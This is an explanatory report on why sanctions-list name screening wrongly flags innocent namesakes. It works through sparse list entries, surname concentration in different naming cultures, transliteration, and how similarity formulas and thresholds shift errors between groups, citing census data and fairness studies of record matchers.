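Some entries give a reviewer almost nothing to compare. The UN listed Abbas Rashidi in 2008 for work on uranium enrichment at Natanz, in Iran. His entry has his name, three respellings and his role, but no birth date, birthplace, nationality, passport number or address. The entry for Abbas Rezaee Ashtiani, listed on the same day, has the same gaps and no respellings. Recent entries can have gaps too. In February 2026, the UN listed a Sudanese militia commander, Gedo Hamdan Ahmed, without a birth date.

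In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) studied about a million records from sanctions lists and other public sources, including registers of politicians and companies. The median record had five fields filled in. Two records from Pakistan's list of proscribed persons described men named Khalid Mehmood. A matching program that OpenSanctions had used in production gave the pair a score of 0.98, near the maximum, for being the same person. They are different people, with different fathers and national identity numbers.

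Those details could clear a third, innocent Khalid Mehmood, but only if the company asked for them. An ordinary sign-up form asks for a birth date, which neither record has, but not for a father's name. When an entry has so little detail, the company has to ask for unusual documents, accept some risk or turn the person away.

It is hard to say how much of the total burden such entries cause. The 20 entries behind so many of the false positives at Persona's customers may combine a common name with few other details, but Persona's chief executive did not describe them. Huyut's test doesn't help here because it left out every listed person without a birth date. The large drop in false positives that Huyut achieved by comparing dates applies only to entries with birth dates.

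### The Sean Byrne of Cloonmull House

The entry that has repeatedly been matched to Sean Byrne is an extreme case. No research could complete it because, by Byrne's account, the person it names never existed. He traces the name to Mac Aviation, an Irish firm that traded in aircraft parts. The firm consisted of a father and son, Thomas and Sean McGuinn, working from a cottage in Drumcliffe, County Sligo. To make it look like a large international business, they signed documents with the names of invented employees, including "Sean Byrne".

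In 2009 US prosecutors charged the McGuinns with illegally exporting American aircraft equipment to Iran. They also charged Sean Byrne, whom they described as the firm's commercial manager. On July 21 that year, the Commerce Department added him to its export-control list, the Entity List. In 2010 prosecutors replaced the indictment, dropping Byrne as a defendant and describing the name as an alias more than fifteen times. Byrne's entry stayed on the Entity List. The address it gave, Cloonmull House, was Thomas McGuinn's home.

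The real Byrne first had trouble because of the entry years ago, when he was living in California and tried to sell some shares. Nasdaq stopped the sale after a background check. A Nasdaq manager told him the match was probably false, but asked for more proof of his California address and questioned him about Mac Aviation by phone. The sale then went through. More recently, DHL held a mounting pole for his Starlink satellite dish until he sent a copy of his passport, and it also required a copy before forwarding a hat.

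Apple, which refused Byrne in 2026, had at least as much information. He had sent identity documents and pointed out that he had never lived at the listed address, but by mid-August Apple had not answered his request for a proper review. Nasdaq and DHL had responded to the match by asking questions, and the Nasdaq manager asked a useful question because he or she knew enough about the entry.

This is Byrne's account alone. Apple did not specify in its message which entry he matched, and he inferred it from a government search page where his name brings up only one result. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 52 apps in Apple's store with direct ties to companies under US sanctions, all with matching details on their store pages. Apple can evidently refuse an innocent man and let real matches through, although different systems may have handled the two.

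The Commerce Department could delete the entry or mark it as an alias of the McGuinns. The two usual corrections, adding a birth date and having the listed person apply for removal, would not work well here because the man never existed.

### Threats, politics and namesakes

Defenders of the lists can fairly object that governments list people for what they are believed to have done, not for their ethnicity. A list of al-Qaeda members will contain many Arabic names, and a list of officials who took part in the invasion of Ukraine many Russian ones. The rise in Slavic names supports this view, since it followed a war and not a change in attitudes to Slavs. The UN list fits this view less well. It has no Vladimirs partly because Russia has a veto, so who is listed depends on diplomatic power as well as on who poses a threat.

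But the objection is only a defence of the people who write the lists. A namesake bears the same burden whether the listing was justified, political or a mistake. Learning that the other Khan deserved to be sanctioned would not have helped the Mr Khan whom Epic Games blocked. Someone could accept every listing as justified and still think it unfair that people with certain names bear most of the burden of a safeguard meant to protect everyone.

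Some false positives are justified when a check might stop a dangerous person who is still alive. The Sean Byrne entry can't stop anyone by that name, though it may still catch a McGuinn who uses the alias again. Other entries may be for people who have died. The Egyptian whom the UN lists with the alias Ahmad Hasan was reportedly killed in Syria in February 2017, according to his entry. The UN has reviewed the entry twice since then and kept it, perhaps because nobody has confirmed the death. Innocent men named Ahmad Hasan can still match it.

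## How many people share a name in different naming cultures

The number of innocent people who match a watchlist entry depends on how common the listed name is among the people checked. Naming customs differ so much that one entry can match almost nobody and another can match thousands, even if the software treats both alike.

### Two calculations

Name concentration is the degree to which a population shares a small number of names. One way to measure it is the chance that two people picked at random have the same name. If a fraction p₁ of the population has one name, p₂ has another, and so on, then:

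chance of sharing = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Each fraction appears squared because both people must have that name. A second calculation concerns a single listed person. If a company checks N innocent people, and a fraction q of them have the listed person's full name, then:

expected namesakes = N × q

In a town of 1,000 people with four surnames, held by 400, 300, 200 and 100 people, the chance that two randomly chosen residents share a surname is about 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%. In a second town of the same size, with 100 surnames held by ten people each, the chance is about 1%. If a government watchlist included an outsider with the first town's most common surname, a filter that compared only surnames would flag 400 innocent people there. It would flag 100 if the outsider had the town's rarest surname. In the second town, it would flag ten people for any local surname.

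If the names on a watchlist were drawn at random from the town, the average entry would have a number of namesakes equal to N multiplied by the chance of sharing a name, or 300 in the first town and ten in the second. Real watchlists are far from random, so a population with very concentrated names may still have few false positives.

The chance that two people share a name is the sum of the squares of each name's share of the population, so moderate differences in concentration have a larger effect on it. Sixteen percent of American men have one of the ten most common male first names, but just under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). If the names within each ten were equally common, two randomly chosen men would have a 0.26% chance of sharing one of those names,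 and two women about 0.06%. Men would therefore have more namesakes than women even on a list with equal numbers of each.

### Why multiplying the parts goes wrong

Counts of full names are rare, and multiplying the share of people who have the given name by the share who have the surname usually gives a poor estimate, because families tend to take both names from the same language or religion. The method works only if people with the surname are as likely as anyone else to have the given name.

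Suppose a town of 1,000 people includes a community of 200, in which 50 people have the given name Ali and 40 have the surname Khan. Nobody outside the community has either name. Multiplying the town-wide shares, 5% for Ali and 4% for Khan, gives an estimate of 0.2%, or two people named Ali Khan. But within the community, the shares are 25% and 20%. If the names are independent there, 5% of the community, or ten people, are named Ali Khan.

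The estimate is five times too low because the community is a fifth of the town. In general, if two names occur only in a group that makes up a share s of the population, and are independent within that group, the true number is 1/s times the estimate. The error is therefore largest for small minorities, and could be fiftyfold for a group that makes up 2% of a service's users.

A rough check on a real name gives a similar result. More than a million Americans had the surname Garcia in 2010, according to the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an opinion from the US regulator of credit reporting. About half would have been women. If 1% of American women are named Maria, which is plausible given how few women have one of the ten most common female names, multiplying the two figures gives roughly 5,000 women named Maria Garcia. A study that the CFPB cites estimated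 more than 25,000. Hispanic people are nearly 19% of the US population, so under the 1/s rule the actual number should be about five times the number from multiplying. The agreement is partly luck, since many women named Maria are not Hispanic.

Even published figures for full names can be far off. The CFPB also quotes a court's statement that more than 125,000 people named David Smith live in the United States. There were about 2.4 million Smiths in 2010, and perhaps 1.2 million were men, so about one in ten of those men would have to be named David. That is hard to believe, because the ten most common male names together cover only 16% of men. The cited study's figure of over 30,000 people named James Smith is far more plausible.

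Multiplying first-name and surname frequencies also overestimates how many people have names from two cultures, such as Mohammad Garcia. An estimate can therefore have about the right total number of namesakes but assign them to the wrong groups.

### What the surname counts show

South Korea's surnames are among the most concentrated and best documented. *Kim, Lee, Park remain three most common surnames* (Choi, 2016) reports the census shares as 21.5% for Kim, 14.7% for Lee, 8.4% for Park, 4.7% for Choi and 4.3% for Chung. The chance that two random South Koreans share one of these five surnames is the sum of the squared shares, 7.9%. No other surname exceeds 2.4%, so the rest add at most about one percentage point. The overall chance of sharing a surname is therefore roughly one in 12.

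In the United States, the chance that two randomly chosen people share a surname must be below 1%. This chance is the sum of the squares of every surname's share of the population, and that sum cannot exceed the largest share. In 2010, 0.8% of the population had the most common surname, Smith.

The ten most common Korean surnames cover 64% of the population, according to Moon (2024) in *What's in a name?*. In China, the ten most common cover about 43%, based on counts from the Ministry of Public Security. The Korea Times (2020) gives the same figure.

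| Population | Commonest surname | Ten commonest surnames | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Kim, 21.5% | 64% | 2015 census, in Choi; top ten from Moon |
| Vietnam | Nguyen, perhaps 30–40% | No good data | Unofficial estimates |
| China | Wang, about 7% | About 43% | 2018, Ministry of Public Security |
| India | Devi, about 5% | About 15% | 2014, unofficial estimates |
| Spain | García, 3.5% | Just under 20% | Undated count, probably from around 2000 |
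| United States | Smith, 0.8% | 4–6% | 2010 Census, worked out from counts in the CFPB opinion |
| Arabic-speaking countries | No good data | No good data | None |

The Korean, Chinese and American figures are the most reliable. Estimates for Vietnam vary widely, but even the lowest would make Nguyen more common in Vietnam than Kim is in Korea. The Spanish count has no date, but its percentages imply a population of about 40 million, which Spain had around the year 2000.

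The Indian figures call for more caution because Devi, which means "goddess", is often a woman's second name rather than a family name. The most serious gap in the data is for Arabic-speaking countries, because the UN and US lists contain so many Arabic names. Compiling a surname table there would be hard, since many people use their father's and grandfather's given names, with or without a family name.

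### The 2020 US Census name files

In April 2026, the US Census Bureau released counts of surnames and, for the first time since 1990, first names. These are the best figures for comparing ethnic groups within one country. The Bureau reported what share of Hispanic people and of white people have one of their group's ten most common surnames. Hispanic people had the highest share of any group and white people the lowest, so the other groups must fall in between. The Washington Times (2026) reported how many surnames cover a quarter of each group.

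| Group, 2020 Census | Ten commonest surnames | Surnames that cover a quarter of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 14.2% | 35 |
| Asian | Between 4.4% and 14.2% | 45 |
| Black | Between 4.4% and 14.2% | 50 |
| American Indian | Between 4.4% and 14.2% | 160 |
| White, no other race or origin | 4.4% | 334 |

Two surnames cover a quarter of South Koreans, and four cover a quarter of people in China. Asian Americans as a group have more varied surnames than people in either country because their families come from many countries. But surname patterns differ within the group. A Korean American may have a surname as common among Korean Americans as Kim is in Seoul, and a Filipino American may have a Spanish surname.

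Lists of each group's most common surnames need particular care. The Associated Press published such lists in a story by Mike Schneider, then deleted them because it had misinterpreted the data.

Hispanic surnames were more concentrated in 2010 than in 2020. In 2010, 26 surnames covered a quarter of Hispanic people, and the top ten covered 16.3%. The figures for white people barely changed between the two censuses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026) explains that the Bureau revised its methods over that period, which may account for part of the decline in Hispanic surname concentration.

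The CFPB concluded from the 2010 figures that matching by name alone was likely to cause more errors for Hispanic, Asian and Black people. (It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, which does not affect the census counts.) The conclusion is reasonable, but the concentration of surnames within a group is only part of the explanation, because a filter compares a listed name with every user, not only with users from one group. The five most common U.S. surnames, including Johnson and Williams, belong mainly to white and Black people, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017). A Black man named Williams can therefore be mistaken for a listed white man, or vice versa, while few people outside the Hispanic population would match a listed Hernandez.

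The files leave out surnames with fewer than 100 holders. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, found that the surname file covers about 90% of the population. In voter records from North Carolina and Florida, the file lacked the surnames of 16–18% of Asian voters, 10–12% of Hispanic voters and 6–11% of white voters. Asian Americans therefore include many people with very rare surnames as well as many with very common ones. Someone whose surname has fewer than 100 holders in the country has hardly any exact namesakes there, whatever the average for their group.

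A larger gap is that, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), the files contain no combinations of first and last names. Anyone who uses them to estimate how many people share a full name has to multiply the frequencies of the parts or find another source. Dasanaike and Imai predicted race better from whole names than from separate parts, as one would expect if the parts are not independent. But they also trained their whole-name model on voter records instead of census tables, which may explain some of the improvement.

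### How given names change the picture

Korean and Chinese parents usually compose a given name from one or two syllables or characters, chosen from many. Many English-speaking parents pick from a much smaller stock of existing names. East Asian people therefore share full names less often than a surname table suggests.

If the ten most common male first names are as popular among American Smiths as among other men, each would belong on average to 1.6% of the roughly 1.2 million male Smiths, or about 19,000 people. South Korea has 10.69 million people named Kim, so about one Kim in 560 would need to have the same given name for a Kim to have that many namesakes. Some Korean given names may be that common, but a Kim with an unusual one could have far fewer namesakes than a James Smith.

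Given names also go in and out of fashion. The Census Bureau found little overlap between the most popular names for babies born in 2020 and the most common names in the whole population. Two people with the same name are therefore probably closer in age than two people chosen at random, which makes a check that compares only birth years less useful.

### What gets lost on the way to a form

Writing East Asian names in the Latin alphabet removes much of their variety. Mandarin has only about 400 distinct syllables without tones, while written Chinese has thousands of characters. A million people surnamed Zhang with one-syllable given names would have at most about 400 different full names in Latin letters, an average of at least 2,500 people per name. Many of these people would have different names in Chinese characters. Vietnamese already uses the Latin alphabet, but foreign forms often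 omit its tone and vowel marks, which has a similar effect.

Different surnames can also merge into one spelling. Zhou (2026) notes in *Asian surnames fastest-growing in US* that both Huang and Wang can become Wong, which is common among families from southern China. If everyone in China with these surnames used that spelling, a listed Huang would share his surname with 135 million people instead of 34 million. In the formula, merging two names with shares p₁ and p₂ raises the chance of sharing a name by 2p₁p₂, so merging two common names does far more harm than merging two rare ones.

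Some Korean surnames that differ in Chinese characters are spelled the same in the Korean alphabet, even before they are converted to Latin letters. In 2015, South Koreans had at least 514 surnames as written in Chinese characters, but only about 191 as written in the Korean alphabet.

Transliteration can also produce several spellings of one name. The Korean surname Chung can also be spelled Jung, Jeong or Cheong, and Zhang can be spelled Chang. This reduces the number of namesakes under exact matching, though fuzzy matching can bring them back.

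Spanish names normally include a surname from each parent. In the Spanish count, about 1,378,000 people have García as their first surname. If 2% of them have López as their second, as in the population at large, about 28,000 people have the surnames García López. A form that has room only for García therefore increases the number of possible matches about fiftyfold. A system that treats López as the only surname compares the person with the wrong group of people.

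Many people have no family name, including most Malaysians and many Indonesians, and some people put their father's given name in the surname box. Given names can be much more concentrated than family names. If Americans used their father's first name as a surname, the ten most common surnames would cover about 16% of people instead of the actual 4–6%, assuming fathers have the same names as men in general. Patronymics, which are names taken from a father, are therefore a likely source of false positives where many men share a few religious names. A watchlist entry for Mohammad Ali might refer to a man named Mohammad whose father is Ali, with no family name to distinguish him from others.

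People with a single name have only one part to compare. Some forms make them repeat it or enter a placeholder such as "unknown". If a system treats the placeholder as part of the name, it may overestimate how similar two strangers' names are when both contain it.

Many Sikh men have the name Singh and many Sikh women the name Kaur, either before a family name such as Gill or in place of one. According to the 2014 estimates, about 35 million people in India had the name Singh, including many who are not Sikh, and 9.5 million had the name Kaur. A passport that lists Singh as the surname may omit the family name that would distinguish its holder from other Singhs. Singh and Kaur usually indicate a person's sex, so a system that compares only the rest of the name loses that information.

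Korean, Chinese and Vietnamese names traditionally begin with the surname, but many people reverse the order when they write in English. A system that accepts either order will miss fewer listed people, but it also treats some different names as the same. Li and Wei can each be a surname or a given name, so a listed Li Wei would match both people surnamed Li with the given name Wei and people surnamed Wei with the given name Li.

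### The test on doctoral graduates

Scholars who link publications to their writers face a similar problem, and some have measured how often a shared name misleads. For *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed to match people with science and engineering doctorates to their later papers. The dissertation records and the publication database shared no identifier, so the researchers began with names.

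To test this, they identified 71,563 graduates who had an ORCID, a unique number that researchers can attach to their work. They then looked for papers published under a matching name within 15 years of graduation. They treated a nickname and its full form, such as Bob and Robert, as equivalent and accepted some matches on initials. They counted a match as correct if the graduate and the paper's author had the same ORCID, and wrong if their ORCIDs differed.

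Only 51,132 of the 379,175 candidate links (13.5%) were correct. Shvadron and colleagues then grouped the graduates by the ethnicity that a separate program predicted from their names. For names classed as East Asian, about 6% of candidate links were correct. The share was considerably higher for West European names. They think the likely cause of the low East Asian share is that many East Asian names are common and similar in structure.

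The researchers corrected most of the errors by using other information. They trained a model to check links using clues such as the similarity between the topics of the dissertation and the paper, citations to the graduate's earlier work, and co-authorship with the graduate's adviser. A second model checked the links that the first accepted. Together, the models accepted 45,446 links, of which 96.9% were correct, with similar accuracy across ethnic groups. They missed about 14% of the correct links. The researchers had trained the models on some of these links, so the results might be somewhat worse for new graduates.

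The 6% figure corresponds to a false alert share of 94%, not to a false positive rate. It also counts papers rather than people, so one namesake with 80 papers adds 80 wrong links, whereas at sign-up he would probably set off a single alert.

The people being compared also differ. A graduate named Wei Zhang shares a name with many authors partly because East Asian scientists publish so many papers, and an AI company's users may have a different mix of names. Only authors with an ORCID could count as right or wrong matches, and researchers in some countries may use ORCID more than others. Most of the graduates had published something, so there were correct links to find, but almost nobody who signs up for a chatbot is on a sanctions list.

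The study is still good evidence that matching by name alone can work much worse for some naming cultures than for others, even when the same rule applies to everyone. It is weaker evidence of how large the gap would be at an AI company, because that also depends on which names are on the company's watchlists.

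## How similarity scores and thresholds treat different names

Name concentration determines how many innocent people have exactly the same name as someone on a watchlist. Fuzzy matching also flags people whose names are only similar, and what counts as similar depends on the scoring formula. Two formulas can rank the same names in opposite orders, so a company's choice of formula affects which users it wrongly flags.

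### Four ways to compare two names

Suppose a watchlist contains four invented people: Catherine Johnson, Mohammed Hassan, Kim Min Jun and Jose Garcia Lopez. Each signs up for a service under a variant of the listed name: Katherine Johnson, Muhammad Hasan, Kim Min Joon and Jose Garcia. Four people who are not on the list also sign up: Catherine Johnston, Mohammed Hussein, Kim Min Jin and Jose Garcia Perez. A good formula would score the variants high and the unlisted people's names low.

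Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters that must change, by insertion, deletion or replacement, to turn one name into the other. Dividing by the length gives a score:

edit similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer name

Changing the listed name, Kim Min Jun, to its variant spelling, Kim Min Joon, takes two edits. The longer name has 12 characters, counting spaces, so the score is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. Kim Min Jin, a stranger's name, differs from the listed name by one character in 11 and scores 0.91, higher than the listed man's own variant.

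Jaro-Winkler similarity starts from the characters that two names share:

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

JW = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

Here a and b are the lengths of the names, m is the number of characters that appear in both at roughly the same position, and t is half the number of those characters that are out of order. The second line adds a bonus based on p, the number of identical characters at the start, up to four. Kim Min Jun and Kim Min Jin share 10 of their 11 characters in the same order, so J is 0.94. The bonus for their identical start raises the score to 0.96.

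Sanction Scanner's *Fuzzy Matching in Anti-Money Laundering Screening*, a guide from a screening vendor, recommends Jaro-Winkler for personal names and transliteration variants. But its bonus for matching opening letters suits some variants better than others. Two full names get the whole bonus if both begin with Kim and a space or both begin with Mohammed, but Catherine and Katherine get none. Moov's open-source screening program also lowers the score of words that start with different letters, which further penalises pairs such as Qasim and Kasim.

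Phonetic codes compare how names sound. Soundex, the oldest of them, keeps the first letter of a name, turns the later consonants into digits and drops the vowels. Similar consonants share a digit, and every code has four characters, with zeros added if necessary. Hassan and Hasan both become H250, as they should, but so does Hussein. Jun, Joon and Jin all become J500, and so do John and Joan, because very little of a short name is left without its vowels. Catherine and Katherine sound the same but get different codes, C365 and K365, because Soundex keeps the first letter.

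Token-set comparison ignores word order and allows for missing words. The program finds the words the two names share and builds three strings: the shared words alone, the shared words plus the rest of one name, and the shared words plus the rest of the other. It then compares the three strings and keeps the highest score. Jose Garcia and Jose Garcia Lopez share every word of the shorter name, so two of the strings are identical and the score is 1.00, compared with 0.65 under plain edit distance.

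The table gives all the scores. For Soundex, it shows how many parts of the listed name have a matching code. The scores in the token-set column are based on edit similarity between the strings.

| Listed name | Compared with | Who it is | Edit | Jaro-Winkler | Soundex | Token set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine Johnson | Katherine Johnson | Same person | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1 of 2 | 0.94 |
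| Catherine Johnson | Catherine Johnston | Stranger | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 of 2 | 0.94 |
| Mohammed Hassan | Muhammad Hasan | Same person | 0.80 | 0.82 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 |
| Mohammed Hassan | Mohammed Hussein | Stranger | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2 of 2 | 0.81 |
| Kim Min Jun | Kim Min Joon | Same person | 0.83 | 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 0.83 |
| Kim Min Jun | Kim Min Jin | Stranger | 0.91 | 0.96 | 3 of 3 | 0.91 |
| Jose Garcia Lopez | Jose Garcia | Same person | 0.65 | 0.93 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 |
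| Jose Garcia Lopez | Jose Garcia Perez | Stranger | 0.82 | 0.95 | 2 of 3 | 0.82 |

These pairs are deliberately hard, and eight comparisons are too few to estimate any group's error rate. But edit distance and Jaro-Winkler score every stranger at least as high as the variant of the listed person's name, so any threshold low enough to catch the variant also flags the stranger. Soundex gives the variant and the stranger the same result in every case. The token-set score ranks the variant above the stranger, but only for the Spanish name.

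The token-set method wrongly flags people too. An unrelated Jose Garcia also scores 1.00 against the listed Jose Garcia Lopez, as does someone whose only name is Jose. Puranam (2025), in *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim, and F. Mohamed have in common?*, describes a similar match at the lender Affirm. A newly hired executive, Manny Alvarez, applied for a loan on his first day and was refused because the system had matched him to Manuel Alvarez Aguirre, a Cuban official under sanctions. Puranam does not specify the formula, but a method that allows for nicknames and missing surnames would produce this match.

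A larger test found the same overlap between variants of a name and other parties' names. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board altered 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists. Some changes kept the meaning, such as "Ltd" for "Limited", while others produced a similar name or address belonging to someone else. Edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and two word-based methods gave both kinds of change about the same average score. The researchers left out people's names because the lists contain so many phonetic transliterations of them. Personal names could therefore be even harder to match correctly.

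No formula that compares letters or sounds can reliably match some variations of a person's name. OpenSanctions gives the example of one man who appears in records as Mohammed Al-Fulan, Mo Alfolan and Mike Fuller. A threshold low enough to match Mohammed Al-Fulan with Mike Fuller would flag a large part of the population.

### Short names and shared parts

One changed letter lowers the edit score of a short name more than that of a long one. With a threshold of 0.85, a name with one edit still causes an alert if it has at least seven characters. Two edits require at least 14 characters, and three require at least 20. Li Wei has six characters, counting the space, so Li Wen scores 0.83 against it and is not flagged. A person with a 20-character Arabic or Spanish name can be flagged even when three letters differ from the listed name.

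Edit distance therefore tends to miss listed people with short names and to flag innocent people with long ones. Jaro-Winkler can reverse this. It gives Li Wei and Li Wen a score of 0.93 because the names differ only at the end, and this is above the same threshold of 0.85, so it produces an alert. This is a serious problem for people with short Chinese names, because Li Wei is also one letter away from Li Fei, Li Lei and Li Mei.

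A shared part can also hide the difference between two names. If both begin with the same c characters, the edit similarity of the whole is roughly:

whole-name score = (c + s × r) / (c + r)

where r is the length of the longer remainder and s is the similarity of the two remainders. Hassan and Hussein alone score only 0.57. Putting "Mohammed " in front of both adds nine identical characters and raises the score to 0.81. Jun and Jin score 0.67 alone and 0.91 after "Kim Min ". The formula takes no account of how many people have the shared part, so eight letters of Mohammed count for as much as eight letters of a surname that belongs to one family.

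OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* describes the same effect in company names. Edit distance scores Sparkles Business Corporation and Sporks Business Corporation as 89% similar. The score falls to 50% once the program sets aside "Business Corporation" as generic.

### The US Treasury's tool and its imitation

OFAC's free public search tool has been available since 2011. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the original version compared names in two ways. It ran Jaro-Winkler on the whole name. It also split the name into parts, compared each with the parts of listed names using both Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and combined the results. The user saw the higher of the two scores.

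Because the tool keeps the higher score, it returns every name that either technique alone would have returned. This reduces misses, but it also combines the false positives of both. In a worked example from Salv, which sells screening software with a similar rule, the rule determined whether an Arabic name triggered an alert. The name scored 0.93 as a whole and 0.641 by its parts, and Salv's program kept the 0.93, which was just above the alert threshold of 0.92.

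OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) reports that an upgrade in January 2021 kept the tool's two old algorithms and added a third. It does not name the new algorithm, but this may be edit distance, which Allen and Hatfield list among the tool's methods. OFAC advised people who had tested the old version to test again because results could differ. A user flagged in 2020 might have passed in 2021, or the reverse, without any change to the list or the name.

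The tool's score depends only on the name. Someone with exactly the same name as a listed man gets a score of 100, even if the listed man was born 40 years earlier on another continent. This is tolerable on a search page for people who then read the full entry, and OFAC asks companies not to connect automated systems to the page.

In June 2026, OpenSanctions added a matcher called "ofac" that imitates the Treasury's tool. OpenSanctions worked out the scoring from OFAC's explanations and the live tool's behaviour, so the matcher's scores are close to the tool's but not identical. The matcher also deducts points when other details conflict, which the Treasury's tool does not do. OpenSanctions' *Matching algorithms* lists these deductions. OpenSanctions recommends a different matcher, logic-v2, for new customers.

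| Conflicting detail | Treasury's tool | "ofac" imitation | logic-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | None | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Year of birth | None | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Day of birth | None | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gender | None | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Logic-v2 differs more in how it compares the names themselves. It first looks up each part of a name in a dictionary, drawn largely from Wikidata, that covers more than 161,000 given and family names in 1.16 million spellings. The entry for Abd al-Karim includes Abdulkarim, the Turkish Abdülkerim and versions in Arabic, Cyrillic and Chinese script. When the dictionary recognises a part, the matcher doesn't have to rely on similar spelling, so it can apply a stricter fuzzy comparison to the remaining parts. It also compares first names only with first names and family names only with family names, if the company supplies them separately.

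A dictionary of this kind should help with Muhammad Hasan and Mohammed Hussein, since the first differs from the listed name only in spelling and the second has a different surname. The benefit depends on how well the dictionary covers a culture's names. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* warns of higher error rates when names are in Arabic, Burmese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or many Indian scripts, especially when the matcher compares names across scripts.

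Two smaller settings in logic-v2 could also affect groups differently. A part of the user's name that is missing from the list entry has a weight of 0.8, while a part of the entry that is missing from the user's name has a weight of 0.2. The score therefore drops less when a user named Jose Garcia is compared with a listed Jose Garcia Lopez than when a user named Jose Garcia Lopez is compared with a listed Jose Garcia, which makes people who give fewer names easier to flag. The matcher also gives family names 1.3 times the normal weight, sensibly, to distinguish people like John Smith and John Gruber. But Koreans share few surnames, so the family name is often the least informative part of a Korean name.

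### What a threshold of 0.85 means

A similarity threshold is meaningful only for the formula that produces the scores. The name Mohammed Hussein scores 0.81 against Mohammed Hassan by edit distance and 0.94 by Jaro-Winkler, so with a threshold of 0.85, a system using edit distance clears him and a system using Jaro-Winkler flags him.

The same can happen with two matchers from one supplier. Suppose an innocent user has exactly the same name as a listed person but a different country and birth year, and neither record gives a full birth date. If the deductions are summed, logic-v2 gives this user 0.65 and the "ofac" imitation gives 0.80. At the default threshold of 0.7, only the second score raises an alert. OpenSanctions suggests a threshold of 0.8 or 0.85 for customers who want fewer false positives from sanctions screening, but 0.5 for one of its older statistical matchers, whose scores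 run lower.

Other suppliers use different scales. Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine* puts the usual customer setting at 80%. OFAC says the slider on the Treasury's tool starts at 100, an exact match. In ComplyAdvantage's *How the Search Algorithm Works*, the score is the predicted probability that an analyst would treat the match as real, and an exact match on the name Muhammad Ali scores only 34. A company that switches suppliers but keeps its old threshold could flag far more or far fewer people.

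Applying three Jaro-Winkler thresholds to the invented names shows how the balance of errors can shift between groups.

| Threshold | Listed people missed | Strangers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, 0.96 | Mohammed Hassan, Kim Min Jun, Jose Garcia Lopez | Catherine Johnston, Kim Min Jin |
| Middle, 0.90 | Mohammed Hassan | All four |
| Loose, 0.80 | None | All four |

With the strict threshold, the check misses the listed Korean person and flags the innocent one. Both errors also occur for the Arabic pair at the middle threshold. They never occur together for the English pair, because changing the first letter lowers the score relatively little when 16 other characters match. Other examples would put the groups in a different order, so the table is not evidence that Jaro-Winkler favours English names in general, but it does show that a fairness test at a single threshold can mislead.

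Studies of matching software have found with real data that fairness can depend on the threshold, though the data mostly covered products and publications rather than people. *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (2024) found that a matcher could look fair at one threshold and strongly biased at another very close to it. In *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (2024), a matcher called Magellan performed about equally well for a majority and a minority group at some thresholds and clearly differently at the others. A company that changes its threshold after a fairness test should therefore repeat the test.

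### Fairness tests on matched records

The most relevant test is in *Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023), which studied entity matching, the general task of deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. The paper evaluated the fairness of 13 matchers on eight datasets, using 11 measures. One matcher followed hand-written rules, seven used traditional machine learning and five used neural networks. Six datasets covered subjects such as songs, cameras and cricketers. The researchers built the other two to test conditions they expected to cause unfair errors.

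The first condition was a watchlist on which one group was over-represented. The researchers took names from COMPAS, a public dataset of American criminal records, and made a mock no-fly list that was 52% Black and 48% white. Their mock passengers were 20% Black and 80% white. They added spelling errors to the listed names and gave the matchers each person's first name, last name and race.

All the traditional matchers with results on this data scored perfectly. The five neural matchers made errors, and a larger share of their alerts was false for Black people than for white people. The smallest gap was 20% against 18%, and the largest was 19% against 5%. A program called Ditto wrongly matched James Brown to "Samanthai Browne", who shared little with him except race and a similar surname.

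Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that Black passengers would be much more likely to be stopped, and they blame the make-up of the list. That make-up can't explain the largest gap by itself. The list was about half Black and half white, so passengers of either race faced a similar number of entries of their own race, which would make the two rates roughly equal. A list that matched the passengers' make-up would have exposed Black passengers to far fewer similar entries. The rest of the gap probably came from the names or from how the neural matchers compared them. The test also used race as a matching field, unlike ordinary sanctions screening.

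The second condition was a group whose names resemble one another. The researchers used a global directory of computer scientists and compared 2,061 academics in China with 1,595 in Germany by name and country, after adding random spelling errors. The test had more than a million pairs of records, of which 0.21% were true matches. The table gives some of the results as misses and false alerts.

| Matcher | Missed, China | Missed, Germany | False alert share, China | False alert share, Germany |
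|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto (neural) | 41% | 15% | 23% | 6% |
| MCAN (neural) | 60% | 30% | 14% | 6% |
| Support vector machine (traditional) | 5% | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| Naive Bayes (traditional) | 1% | 1% | 97% | 42% |

All five neural matchers missed more true matches among the academics in China than among those in Germany. The researchers suggest this is because programs trained on similar names become too sensitive to small differences. Most of the traditional matchers missed fewer true matches among the academics in China. One false match paired Qingming Huang with Qing-Hu Huang.

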